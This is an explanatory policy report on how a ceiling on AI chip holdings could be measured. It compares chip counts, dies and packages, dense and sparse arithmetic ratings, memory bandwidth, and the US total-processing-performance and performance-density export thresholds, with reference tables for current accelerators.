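# Units for capping AI chip holdings: chip counts, processing performance, H100-equivalents and memory bandwidth

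## What a ceiling on AI chip holdings has to measure

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialized for the arithmetic of AI, chiefly multiplying large matrices, much of which it does in parallel. The best-known families are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several governments impose obligations on developers whose models took more than a stated amount of computation to train. A ceiling on holdings would go further by capping what a country or company may own. Its drafters would have to state the cap in some unit, and because chips differ in several ways, the choice of unit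 determines much of what the rule restrains.

### What limits a chip's speed

The most familiar measure of an accelerator is its arithmetic rate in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is a single multiplication or addition. The H100, Nvidia's 2022 flagship, peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 989 TFLOP/s.

That figure holds for only one number format, which sets how many bits represent each number. An arithmetic rating is close to useless unless it states the bit length. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise, but it also reduces the data to move and the work in each multiplication. According to Epoch AI, halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. Developers have learned to make models work with less precise numbers, and the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

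The numbers a chip multiplies are stored mostly in stacks of fast memory beside the processor. Memory capacity limits how large a model the chip can hold. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can move to and from that memory each second, and a chip that multiplies numbers faster than its memory can supply them is idle part of the time. Large models don't fit on a single chip, so the speed of the links between chips also matters. Makers use their fastest links to join a limited group of chips, 8 in a typical server or 72 in Nvidia's newer racks. Outside this interconnect group, data travels over a slower network.

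### Training and inference

To train a model, chips run text or other data through it, measure how far the output is from the target, and compute a small correction (a gradient) for each of the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up. Large runs spread this work over thousands of chips that must repeatedly exchange gradients, so slow links between them leave chips idle. Because the chips process a lot of text at once, they use each parameter they fetch from memory in many multiplications. The speed of training therefore tends to depend on how fast the chips do arithmetic, provided the links are fast enough.

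Inference is the use of a finished model. The chips read the whole prompt in one pass ("prefill"), then write the answer one token, or word fragment, at a time ("decode"). *Not all "AI Chips" do the same thing*, a blog post by sgopaluni, uses the example of Llama 3.3 70B, whose 70 billion parameters fill 140 GB at two bytes each. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the model has to be split across two linked H100s. For every new token the pair must read all 140 GB, which takes about 21 milliseconds at their combined 6.7 TB/s. The arithmetic for that token, roughly two operations per parameter, would take 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed. With a single user, the chips therefore spend almost all their time reading memory, and ten times the arithmetic rate would hardly speed up the answer. Operators use the chips more fully by serving many users together, so that one read of the parameters serves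 them all, but each conversation needs its own memory. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes AI agent workloads that leave both arithmetic and bandwidth underused because memory capacity runs out.

Google now designs separate chips for training and inference. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the training chip, the TPU 8t, a peak of 12,600 TFLOP/s at 4 bits and a memory bandwidth of 6.5 TB/s. The inference chip, the TPU 8i, has 10,100 TFLOP/s and 8.6 TB/s. Which chip counts as bigger depends on the measure, because the 8t has about a quarter more processing performance while the 8i has almost a third more memory bandwidth.

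### Holdings, clusters and training runs

A ceiling on chip holdings is easy to confuse with a limit on a training run, which caps the total arithmetic used to train a single model. That total is measured in FLOP, a count of operations, while holdings are a capacity to perform operations over time. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit rate, a common assumption for large runs, perform about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. At that rate they need about 290 days to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Ten thousand H100s need about a month. A ceiling of a thousand H100s therefore makes large models slow to train but doesn't forbid any particular model. To make it work as a limit on training, a drafter has to decide how long a run to assume.

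The other is a limit on a cluster, meaning chips that work together at one site or over one network. One draft treaty text sets this limit at 16 H100-equivalents. By itself, a cluster limit lets a holder own any number of small clusters, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. They find it more promising to restrict the connections between groups of chips. In their example, the owner keeps 128 chips with fast connections to each other, but can't use them to train jointly with chips outside the group because the outside connection has enough bandwidth only for the tokens sent during inference, not for the gradients exchanged during training.

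A holdings ceiling covers idle chips and chips scattered over many sites, which a cluster limit can miss, but it doesn't cover renting. A company that owns no accelerators can rent thousands from a cloud provider without either of them breaking the rule, as long as the provider is within its own ceiling. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sort the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements, listing identity checks on cloud customers and prior approval of training runs separately from production caps and chip registries. A drafter worried about use as well as ownership will probably need both kinds of measure.

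### Reference table

The table gives ratings per chip. Arithmetic performance is in dense TFLOP/s, or in integer operations where marked. "Dense" means the chip performs every multiplication, including those by zero. A dash means the chip has no separate 4-bit rating.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 624 (integer) | 1,248 (integer) | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 8 |
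| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 8 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | – | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 8 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 8 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 2,615 | – | 256 GB | 6.0 TB/s | 8 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 278 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 72 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 72 |
| Google Ironwood | 2,307 | 4,614 | – | 192 GiB (206 GB) | 7.4 TB/s | 9,216 |
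| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | – | 96 GB | 2.9 TB/s | 64 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 1,504 (integer) | – | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 384 |

The Rubin row comes from NVIDIA's product page and the Ironwood row from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. The GB300's dense rates come from *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. The other seven rows are the commonly cited ratings for the server version of each chip, and anyone writing them into a rule should first check them against a dated datasheet. Ironwood is the newest Google chip on general sale. In mid-November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed all four eighth-generation systems, including the 8t and 8i, as "coming soon". The last column should be read with care because Nvidia's rack has switches between its 72 chips, whereas data crossing a Google pod of thousands may have to hop through many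 chips.

Chip makers' own tables can mislead because they mix dense and sparse figures. Many chips can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a set pattern. The sparse rating assumes that they do, and it can be double the dense one. NVIDIA's page for the GB300 gives totals for a rack of 72 chips. Its 8-bit total works out at 10,000 TFLOP/s per chip, twice the dense rate that SemiAnalysis gives, and its 16-bit total is also doubled. The 8-bit and 16-bit totals on the page for the newer Rubin rack are dense. At 16 bits, the Rubin rack is 60% faster than the GB300 rack in dense terms, at 288,000 TFLOP/s against 180,000. But the GB300 page lists the sparse figure of 360,000, which makes the Rubin rack look a fifth slower.

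Halving every figure suspected of being sparse doesn't reliably give the dense rate. At 4 bits, the GB300's sparse rate is only a third higher than its dense rate. Rubin's 4-bit rate is listed as 50,000 per chip for "inference" and 35,000 for "training", and only the footnotes show that the higher figure is sparse.

Specifying only the bit length can also give misleading ratings. The GB300 page lists about 330 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second per chip, a thirtieth of the rate for 8-bit floating-point operations. Both rates assume sparsity, and the dense integer rate is half as high, about 165 trillion. A rule that counted dense 8-bit integer operations would rate a GB300 at roughly a quarter of an A100.

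Ratings also change. When Rubin launched in January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s. Nvidia's page now lists 19.2 TB/s, about 13% less. A rule that refers to "the maker's specification" should include the date of the specification it uses.

### Five tests for a unit

If a holder replaces every H100 with one Rubin, the number of chips stays the same, but memory capacity grows by a factor of 3.6, 16-bit arithmetic performance by 4, memory bandwidth by 5.7 and 8-bit arithmetic performance by 8.8. All of these measures are correct, so choosing among them requires other criteria. A good unit tracks the capability of concern, can be checked by an outsider, adds up across chips, keeps its meaning over time and is hard to design around.

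Most importantly, the unit has to track the capability that the ceiling is meant to limit, so the drafter must say which capability that is. The H20 has 15% of the H100's 16-bit processing rate but about a fifth more memory bandwidth. Under a ceiling meant to slow the training of large models, it should count as a small chip. If the aim is to limit how many AI agents a country can run, it may deserve to count for about as much as an H100. The choice of unit also affects how much a whole stockpile appears to grow. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) estimates 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agent workloads, compared with 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit arithmetic. A holder whose stockpile grew in the same way could truthfully have told an inspector that its capacity had grown 2.6-fold, while its capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold. The capability of concern may also change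 over time. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on the initial training of models but expect that agreements may later have to deal with inference.

The easiest quantities to verify are those an inspector can see. In the simplest method Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras. Any unit that can be worked out from a chip's model number, such as arithmetic rate or bandwidth, requires only that count and an agreed table of ratings. Delivered throughput is harder to verify because it depends on the software and the task, so both sides would have to agree on a test. Sales records are a weaker substitute for a visit. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Sales records are also more useful for some units than for others. Nvidia's financial reports combine the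 H100 and H200. This doesn't affect a total in FLOP/s, because the two chips have identical arithmetic ratings, but the H200 has 43% more bandwidth, so Epoch AI had to model the changeover between them to estimate the bandwidth shipped.

Delivered work doesn't add up across chips the way arithmetic rates and bandwidths do. One H100 cannot hold the 140 GB model from the earlier example but two linked H100s can, so the pair's output is not the sum of what each could do alone. Interconnect groups don't add either, because ten racks of 72 chips do not make a group of 720. A total of rated performance is best read as an upper bound, which the holder could reach only if links and software never slowed the chips.

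A unit can become a less accurate measure of computing power as chips change. The H100's 8-bit rate is twice its 16-bit rate, while Rubin's 8-bit rate is more than four times its 16-bit rate, so a ceiling in 16-bit operations would miss more of what new chips can do. This problem should grow more slowly in future, because Epoch AI sees little or no room for formats to shrink below 4 bits. Chip counts become outdated faster. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of TPUs from Broadcom, Google's chip partner, rose by about 65% in units and doubled in computing power. Better algorithms also change what a given chip can achieve, which no hardware unit captures. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the possibility that dangerous capabilities will need less compute as a central problem for enforcement.

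The last test assumes that chip designers will adapt their products to the rules. Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market when US export rules were based on arithmetic performance (they use total processing performance, which multiplies speed by bit length). It cut the arithmetic performance and kept the bandwidth. A ceiling on the number of packages, the finished parts that go onto a circuit board, would reward putting more chips in each package. *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*, in Tom's Hardware, already describes a TPU 8i Max with two chips on one package. Google presumably did this for ordinary commercial reasons, but the same step would halve a holder's count. A unit that combines arithmetic, memory and links would be harder to design around, but it needs a formula with weights, and the parties could dispute every weight.

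## Counting chips: what counts as one and what a count misses

The simplest cap limits the number of chips a party may own, for example to 100,000 accelerators. This needs no formula, but the rule must define what counts as one chip, because "chip" can mean several different objects, and which chips count, because a great many processors can run AI models, including the one in a gaming PC.

### What one chip is

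A factory prints many copies of a processor on a silicon wafer and then cuts the wafer into dies. A packaging plant mounts one or more dies and stacks of memory on a common base, which makes a package. Server makers attach packages to boards, put the boards in servers and, in the newest systems, wire a whole rack of servers together. Counting dies or packages gives the same number for the H100, because each package has a single processor die. In Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, the standard package has two.

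Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwells. In the transcript, *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), he adds that each Blackwell has "two GPUs in it in one large package". Epoch AI concludes that the 6 million were dies and that Nvidia had shipped 3 million packages. Huang also compared 20 million GPUs, the expected total for Blackwell and the first Rubins, with 4 million for the whole life of Hopper, the H100's generation. That is a fivefold increase in dies but a two-and-a-half-fold increase in packages, from 4 million to about 10 million.

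Nvidia has changed its convention for counting GPUs twice. In March 2025 it announced that it would count dies instead of packages from Rubin onwards. The first Rubin rack would therefore be called NVL144, although it had 72 packages, like the NVL72 rack before it (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025, *NVIDIA GTC 2025*). Nvidia later went back to counting packages and renamed the rack NVL72, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. A 2025 contract for 144 GPUs and a 2026 contract for 72 could therefore describe the same machine.

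One argument for counting dies is that their size is capped, because a lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once, whereas a package can grow by adding dies. But dies vary widely. A Rubin package, as Patel and colleagues described the design, has two compute dies, two more for communication with other chips, and about a hundred memory dies in eight stacks. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes a Broadcom part with four compute dies, one communication die and six memory modules. A rule would have to specify compute dies, and even then it would treat AMD harshly, because AMD builds its MI300X family with eight small compute dies per package. A server with eight of these packages would count as 64 dies.

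| System | Packages | Compute dies | 16-bit TFLOP/s per package | 16-bit TFLOP/s per compute die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 server | 8 | 8 | 989 | 989 |
| AMD MI325X server | 8 | 64 | 1,307 | 163 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack | 72 | 144 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Nvidia Rubin rack | 72 | 144 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

A cap on compute dies would count each MI325X as eight H100s, although an MI325X does only a third more arithmetic than one H100.

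Boards and servers make worse units. Patel and colleagues described a planned Blackwell server with sixteen single-die packages, mounted in pairs on eight modules. It would have counted as eight modules or sixteen packages. A server with eight ordinary two-die packages has the same amount of processor silicon but counts as eight either way. A limit on servers or racks would be the easiest to check by sight, but it would count an H100 server and a far more powerful GB300 rack as one each.

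For most purposes the package is probably the right unit to count, because it is the part with a model number and a published specification. The drafter should also record the number of compute dies in each listed model and say what happens when a new model has more. Google's two-chip TPU 8i Max could then count as two.

### Which chips count

Koopmanschap and Barten note that an agreement has to specify which chip types it tracks. They analyze AI accelerators and leave open whether consumer GPUs could also be used to break an agreement. Epoch AI's sales estimates omit chips for self-driving cars and gaming GPUs, though some AI practitioners use gaming GPUs. The estimates also treat sales of the L40, a weaker data center GPU, as zero. These shortcuts are sensible for estimating the world's computing power, but a cap on holdings that omits a type of chip would allow unlimited ownership of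 that chip.

A drafter can define the covered chips with a list of models, but then a new model stays outside the ceiling until someone adds it. A minimum performance threshold automatically covers any new model that meets it. One possible threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, which Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) attributes to the GAIN AI Act, a US bill that would make chipmakers meet domestic demand before exporting advanced chips. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (989 TFLOP/s times 16 bits).

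Using that line to decide which chips count toward a ceiling would give some strange results. The A100, released in 2020, has a TPP of 4,992 and would just count. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming card, would also count, with a TPP of about 6,700 based on its advertised specifications. But the H20 has a TPP of only 2,368, so a company could fill data centers with H20s and none would count, even though each has more memory and more memory bandwidth than an H100.

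A second test, on memory bandwidth, would close that gap. If a chip counted whenever it had a TPP above 4,800 or a bandwidth above 3 TB/s, the H20 would count. US law already uses both measures together. The law firm Pillsbury describes a tariff from January 2026 that applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s, or with values in a second, narrower pair of ranges. The ranges fit the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X, which the White House gave as examples. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but is not covered because its bandwidth is 3,350 GB/s. Ranges like these suit a tariff aimed at particular products, but a ceiling on holdings needs thresholds with no upper limit so that it also covers the next generation of chips.

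Gaming cards are the hardest case. The RTX 5090 has about two-fifths of the H100's TPP, which leaves no wide performance gap where a drafter could put the line. The card differs more in what surrounds the processor, with 32 GB of memory against the H100's 80 GB and no fast direct links to other cards. This makes it a poor choice for training large models, though less so for running small ones. Small desktop machines are also a hard case. NVIDIA advertises the DGX Spark, a compact computer for AI developers, with up to 1,000 TFLOP/s at 4 bits. That gives a TPP of at most 4,000, just under the line.

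Counting every such device would mean keeping track of private homes and computer shops, which is a lot of work for a small part of the world's AI capacity. Leaving them all out would let a company buy them in bulk. A workable compromise might be to exempt each owner's first hundred or so and count the rest.

Older accelerators can make up a much larger share of a company's chip count than of its computing power. Amazon has disclosed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 the company also deployed between 200,000 and 1 million older Trainium and Inferentia chips, each about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2. Amazon's total could thus be anything from 1.6 million to 2.4 million chips. At the upper end, the older chips would make up two-fifths of the count but only about a fifth of the computing power. A rough figure for older chips may therefore be good enough for estimating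 computing power, but not for enforcing a cap on the number of chips.

At 30% of a Trainium2, the older chips would have a TPP of about 3,200, so the 4,800 threshold would exclude them from the count. That would simplify the paperwork, but a million of them would still have the combined rating of 200,000 H100s. A drafter could set a low minimum and count, say, five weak chips as one, but the rule would then involve rating chips as well as counting them.

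The rule should also state when a chip stops counting. Epoch AI assumes a data center GPU typically lasts between three and six years, so a large holder will always have some that are broken or in storage. The safest approach is to count each chip until an inspector has seen it destroyed, because chips reported as retired could otherwise come back into service.

### Equal counts, unequal computing power

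Once the definitions are in place, a count is exact, but it can miss much of the growth in computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65%, while their total computing power doubled. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, put that quarter's total at roughly 800,000 chips. The average chip therefore went from about 2.1 H100-equivalents to 2.5, up roughly a fifth in three months.

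The cause was a shift to more powerful chips. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of the TPU 8i during its fiscal third quarter, which probably explains part of the shift. One quarter during a product change doesn't establish a trend, but an inspector who counted only chips would have missed much of what Google gained.

A ceiling on the count would also change what people buy. Without one, a buyer looks for the cheapest computing power, and this often comes from modest chips. Epoch AI puts the price of a GB300 at $38,000 to $49,000 and cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. That works out at $15 to $20 per 16-bit TFLOP/s for the GB300 and $6 for the Trainium2. (The comparison leaves out networking and power, and sets a market price against Amazon's own cost, but Amazon does face roughly that choice.)

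Now suppose that Amazon has reached its ceiling on chip count. Each Trainium2 then takes the place of a GB300, which could do almost four times as much arithmetic per second. The limit is now the number of chips rather than money, so it makes sense for Amazon to hold the strongest chips available, even at three times the price per unit of computing, and to give up its weakest chips first. NVIDIA lists a facility with 40,000 Rubin GPUs at 160 million TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, while 40,000 A100s would provide about 12.5 million.

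The same incentive favors packages with more dies, such as Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, due in 2027. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues described plans for it to have four compute dies and twice the 4-bit performance of Rubin. Makers of smaller, cheaper accelerators would be at a disadvantage.

If two countries agreed to the same cap on chip count, one could still end up with far more computing performance. Suppose the United States and China could each hold 100,000 chips, and the United States filled its allowance with Rubins while China used Huawei's Ascend 910C. The United States would have more than five times China's 16-bit performance and almost twelve times its 8-bit performance. China would have good reason to reject such a deal as long as export controls kept it from buying the best chips.

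### Why count chips at all

Even so, a count has practical advantages that no other unit has, because a chip is a physical object with a serial number. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would track each new accelerator from the factory through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. Seven of the eight treaty proposals they compare include a registry of chip locations. An inspector can check such a registry against the machines in a facility without knowing how fast any of them is.

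A chip count has the fewest steps at which two parties can disagree, because every other unit needs the count too. It doesn't depend on whether performance is rated as sparse or dense, or on whether the maker has revised its datasheet. A rating might matter only in deciding whether a chip meets the minimum for inclusion, and for most data center chips the answer is obvious.

The advantage is much smaller without access to the holder's sites or records. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production of Ascend chips range from 200,000 (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (a SemiAnalysis projection). Epoch AI suspects that the low figure may include only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, which would explain part of the gap. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, 1.8 times the number Amazon later disclosed. A count made from the outside is therefore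 less exact than it looks, but it is no less reliable than a total in FLOP/s or bandwidth, because the same errors carry over into those totals.

Chip counts work best for short-lived rules covering identical chips, such as a license for a single shipment of one model, and worst as a permanent limit on a mixed stockpile.

### The US licensing tiers of early 2026

In early 2026 the US Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, with stricter conditions for larger purchases. The reported tiers were set in numbers of a named chip, the Nvidia GB300. According to Fudan University's summary of the press reports, purchases of fewer than 1,000 GB300s, "or chips with equivalent computing capacity", would have been treated most lightly. Buyers in a middle tier would have needed US government clearance before applying for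 a license. Above 200,000 GB300s for a single entity, the host government would have had to give security assurances and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI.

Alper and Nellis, reporting for Reuters on a draft document, give somewhat different steps. In their account, foreign firms would have needed government-to-government assurances for up to 100,000 chips, and installations of up to 200,000 could have required visits by US officials. Small orders would have been exempt only if the buyer agreed to use software that stopped the chips from being linked to others in a cluster. Without that condition, a large buyer could have split one order among many small firms and combined the chips afterwards.

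These were conditions on purchases, not a ceiling on what anyone could own, but their wording has lessons for a ceiling. One problem is that "GB300" is ambiguous, because Nvidia also uses the name for a "superchip" that combines two GPU packages with an ordinary processor. A thousand superchips contain 2,000 packages, while a thousand GPUs as Huang counted them in October 2025 would be only 500 packages. Tom's Hardware wrote of "1,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs", which most readers would take to mean 1,000 packages. A legal text should define the unit to avoid a possible fourfold difference in the count.

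The phrase about equivalent capacity matters even more, because it makes the GB300 a unit for measuring every other chip's performance. 1,000 GB300s equal about 17,000 H20s in 16-bit arithmetic but only 2,000 in memory bandwidth. It is unclear from the published accounts which measure the draft used.

The question became less urgent when the Commerce Department withdrew the draft on March 13, about two weeks after sending it to other agencies for comment. Freifeld (2026), in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, found no reason in the official posting, and an administration official told Bloomberg Government that the discussions had been preliminary. In November the department put a different rule into force. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds license requirements for chips going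 to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, and for chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

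## Rating a chip by total processing performance

The draft licensing tiers of early 2026 referred to chips with computing capacity "equivalent" to that of GB300s. Applying that wording requires a way to rate one chip against another, and US export law already has one. Since October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, has sorted chips by total processing performance (TPP). The drafter of a ceiling could copy the TPP formula unchanged, but BIS wrote it to classify one chip at a time, and some of its features make less sense when ratings are added up across many chips.

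### The legal definition

BIS (2023) gives the formula in its notes to entry 3A090 of the US control list:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and matrix multiplication is mostly this step repeated. The formula multiplies by 2 because datasheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. An H100 can do 494.5 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates per second, which Nvidia advertises as 989 TFLOP/s. A calculation that starts from the advertised rate therefore leaves out the 2 and multiplies by the bit length alone. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China (updated)* (2024) describes the calculation as doubling a GPU's highest throughput before multiplying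 by the bit length, but doing that with a datasheet figure gives twice the chip's legal rating.

The bit length used to calculate total processing performance (TPP) is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. Operators who save memory by storing a model's parameters in 4 bits often still multiply them by 16-bit numbers, and those operations count as 16-bit. The length of the running total to which the products are added doesn't affect TPP, although some chips slow down when they keep that total at high precision. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card does 8-bit multiplication at half speed if the totals are 32 bits long instead of 16, but its TPP reflects the full speed.

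Under the remaining notes, the rate must be a dense rate and the highest theoretically possible. BIS presumes this to be the highest rate that the maker claims in its published material. If a chip's formats give different results, the highest one counts. If a chip has several processing units, its TPP is the sum of theirs.

BIS added much of this detail in response to complaints about the 2022 version of the rule, which multiplied bits by "TOPS", or trillions of operations per second. One commenter objected that the rule didn't define an operation and that the industry had no consistent definition. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. Engineers could have reached results that differed by a factor of two for the same chip, depending on whether they counted a multiply-accumulate as one operation or two.

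### Worked ratings

The H100's total processing performance is 989 × 16 = 15,824 using its 16-bit rate and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 using its 8-bit rate. The small difference comes from rounding on the datasheet. For the H20, both formats give 2,368 (148 × 16 and 296 × 8).

The GB300's 16-bit and 8-bit rates each give a total processing performance of 40,000, but its dense 4-bit rate of 15,000 TFLOP/s gives 60,000. Its legal rating is 60,000 because the highest value counts. Using the sparse 4-bit rate by mistake would give 80,000.

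The table applies the formula to the dense ratings in the reference table. The highest number in each row is the chip's TPP.

| Chip | From 16-bit rate | From 8-bit rate | From 4-bit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 2,368 | – |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 10,672 | 10,392 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 12,032 | – |
| Nvidia H100, H200 | 15,824 | 15,832 | – |
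| AMD MI325X | 20,912 | 20,920 | – |
| Google Ironwood | 36,912 | 36,912 | – |
| Nvidia GB300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

### What multiplying by bit length assumes

Multiplying a chip's speed by bit length relies on the rule of thumb that halving the bit length doubles the speed. Where the rule holds, as it does on the A100, the rating is the same in every number format, so a maker can't raise it by advertising the chip's speed in a shorter format.

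Newer chips break the rule because a multiplier circuit shrinks more than in proportion to the length of its inputs. A designer can fit more than two 4-bit multipliers in the space of one 8-bit multiplier, though whether to do so is a commercial choice. The GB200 has the same 16-bit and 8-bit rates as its successor, the GB300, but its 4-bit rate is exactly twice its 8-bit rate, so its TPP is 40,000. Nvidia raised the 4-bit rate by half in the GB300, which lifted the TPP to 60,000. A developer who trains models in 8 bits gains no arithmetic speed from the change, but each GB300 would count for 50% more than a GB200 under a TPP ceiling.

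The formula also weights each operation in proportion to the length of its numbers, so a 4-bit multiplication counts for a quarter as much as a 16-bit one. This undercounts the 4-bit multiplication when a model answers equally well with 4-bit numbers, because the shorter operation then does the same job. A developer whose training run fails at anything below 16 bits can't use the chip's 4-bit speed at all, even though that speed may determine the chip's rating.

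Rubin, for example, does 4 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100. For work that tolerates 4-bit precision, it is almost 18 times as fast, because the H100 has no 4-bit mode and has to use its 8-bit one. Rubin's TPP is about 9 times the H100's, which overstates its advantage for 16-bit work and understates it for 4-bit work. Drafters should know that TPP is a compromise between the two, though not an absurd one.

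Very long numbers cause a similar problem. Physicists use 64-bit arithmetic for simulations, but AI developers have almost no use for it. A processor that did only 64-bit arithmetic would need just 75 TFLOP/s to reach a TPP of 4,800, the main threshold for export control.

US regulators have had trouble with number formats before. Their formula of the 1990s, composite theoretical performance, also counted operations on short numbers. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (Federal Register, 2006) reports that the agencies concerned had concluded the formula couldn't keep up with changes in computer design. The formula gave similar ratings to clusters of cheap, widely available processors and to special-order machines that mattered far more for national security. Its replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits,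 so it suits weapons simulation but is nearly useless for rating AI hardware.

### The link-speed test and the chips designed to avoid it

The first controls on AI chips, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a license for China if a chip both scored at least 4,800 on the earlier version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. The link-speed test was reasonable in principle, since large training runs need fast links. But Nvidia could avoid the license requirement by keeping a chip below either threshold.

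Nvidia chose to reduce link speed and leave AI arithmetic speed unchanged. The A800 was an A100 with links cut from 600 to 400 GB/s, and the H800 was an H100 with links cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. They therefore had the same TPPs as the originals, 4,992 and about 15,800. Chinese companies could legally buy both for about a year.

BIS concluded that chips the 2022 rule didn't cover could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and in October 2023 it dropped the link-speed test. Nvidia had designed its chips for China around link speed, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Only the arithmetic test remained, so the A800 and H800 needed licenses like any other chip above 4,800.

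In the published rule, BIS replied to a comment by saying that it was retaining the link-speed parameter, but the new text of 3A090 doesn't contain one. A separate entry, which covers much weaker chips under lighter controls, still has a link-speed test at 150 GB/s. A drafter who copies from the rule should rely on the legal text and ignore the commentary.

The episode also suggests that a ceiling should count any chip that exceeds either of two thresholds, so that a designer has to reduce both features to escape it. If only chips that exceed both thresholds count, the designer can reduce just the feature customers will miss least.

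### Performance density and the current thresholds

Without the link-speed test, BIS still needed a way to address buyers who might use many weaker chips in place of a few strong ones. It added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters. The area includes on-chip caches but excludes stacks of memory and any die made with older, flat ("planar") transistors. A high density generally indicates a newer and more efficient design. CSET points out that lowering the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 for every chip would have covered discontinued data center chips and ordinary gaming cards, which the government didn't want to control.

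The H100's die measures 814 mm<sup>2</sup>, which gives a performance density of about 19. The A100's die is slightly larger, at 826 mm<sup>2</sup>, and its performance density is 6.0. BIS set its main performance density threshold at 5.92 and its main TPP threshold at 4,800, both just below the A100's values.

| TPP | Performance density | Data center chip | Other chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Full license | License exception |
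| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Full license | Not controlled |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | License exception | Not controlled |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | License exception | Not controlled |
| Anything lower | | Not controlled | Not controlled |

These are the 2023 rule's categories, and their practical effect depends on the destination. To use the exception for China, an exporter must notify BIS and wait 25 days in case it objects. The remote-access rule of November 2026 builds on the same control-list entry.

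The H20, one of Nvidia's next chips for China, needed no license under the 2023 thresholds. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below the 2,400 line, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 limit for chips in the range just under that line. Nvidia made it from the same large die as the H100, with much of the arithmetic capability disabled. If Nvidia had put the same performance on a die smaller than 740 mm<sup>2</sup>, the density would have reached 3.2 and the chip would have fallen under the rule, so density limits give designers a reason to use more silicon than they need.

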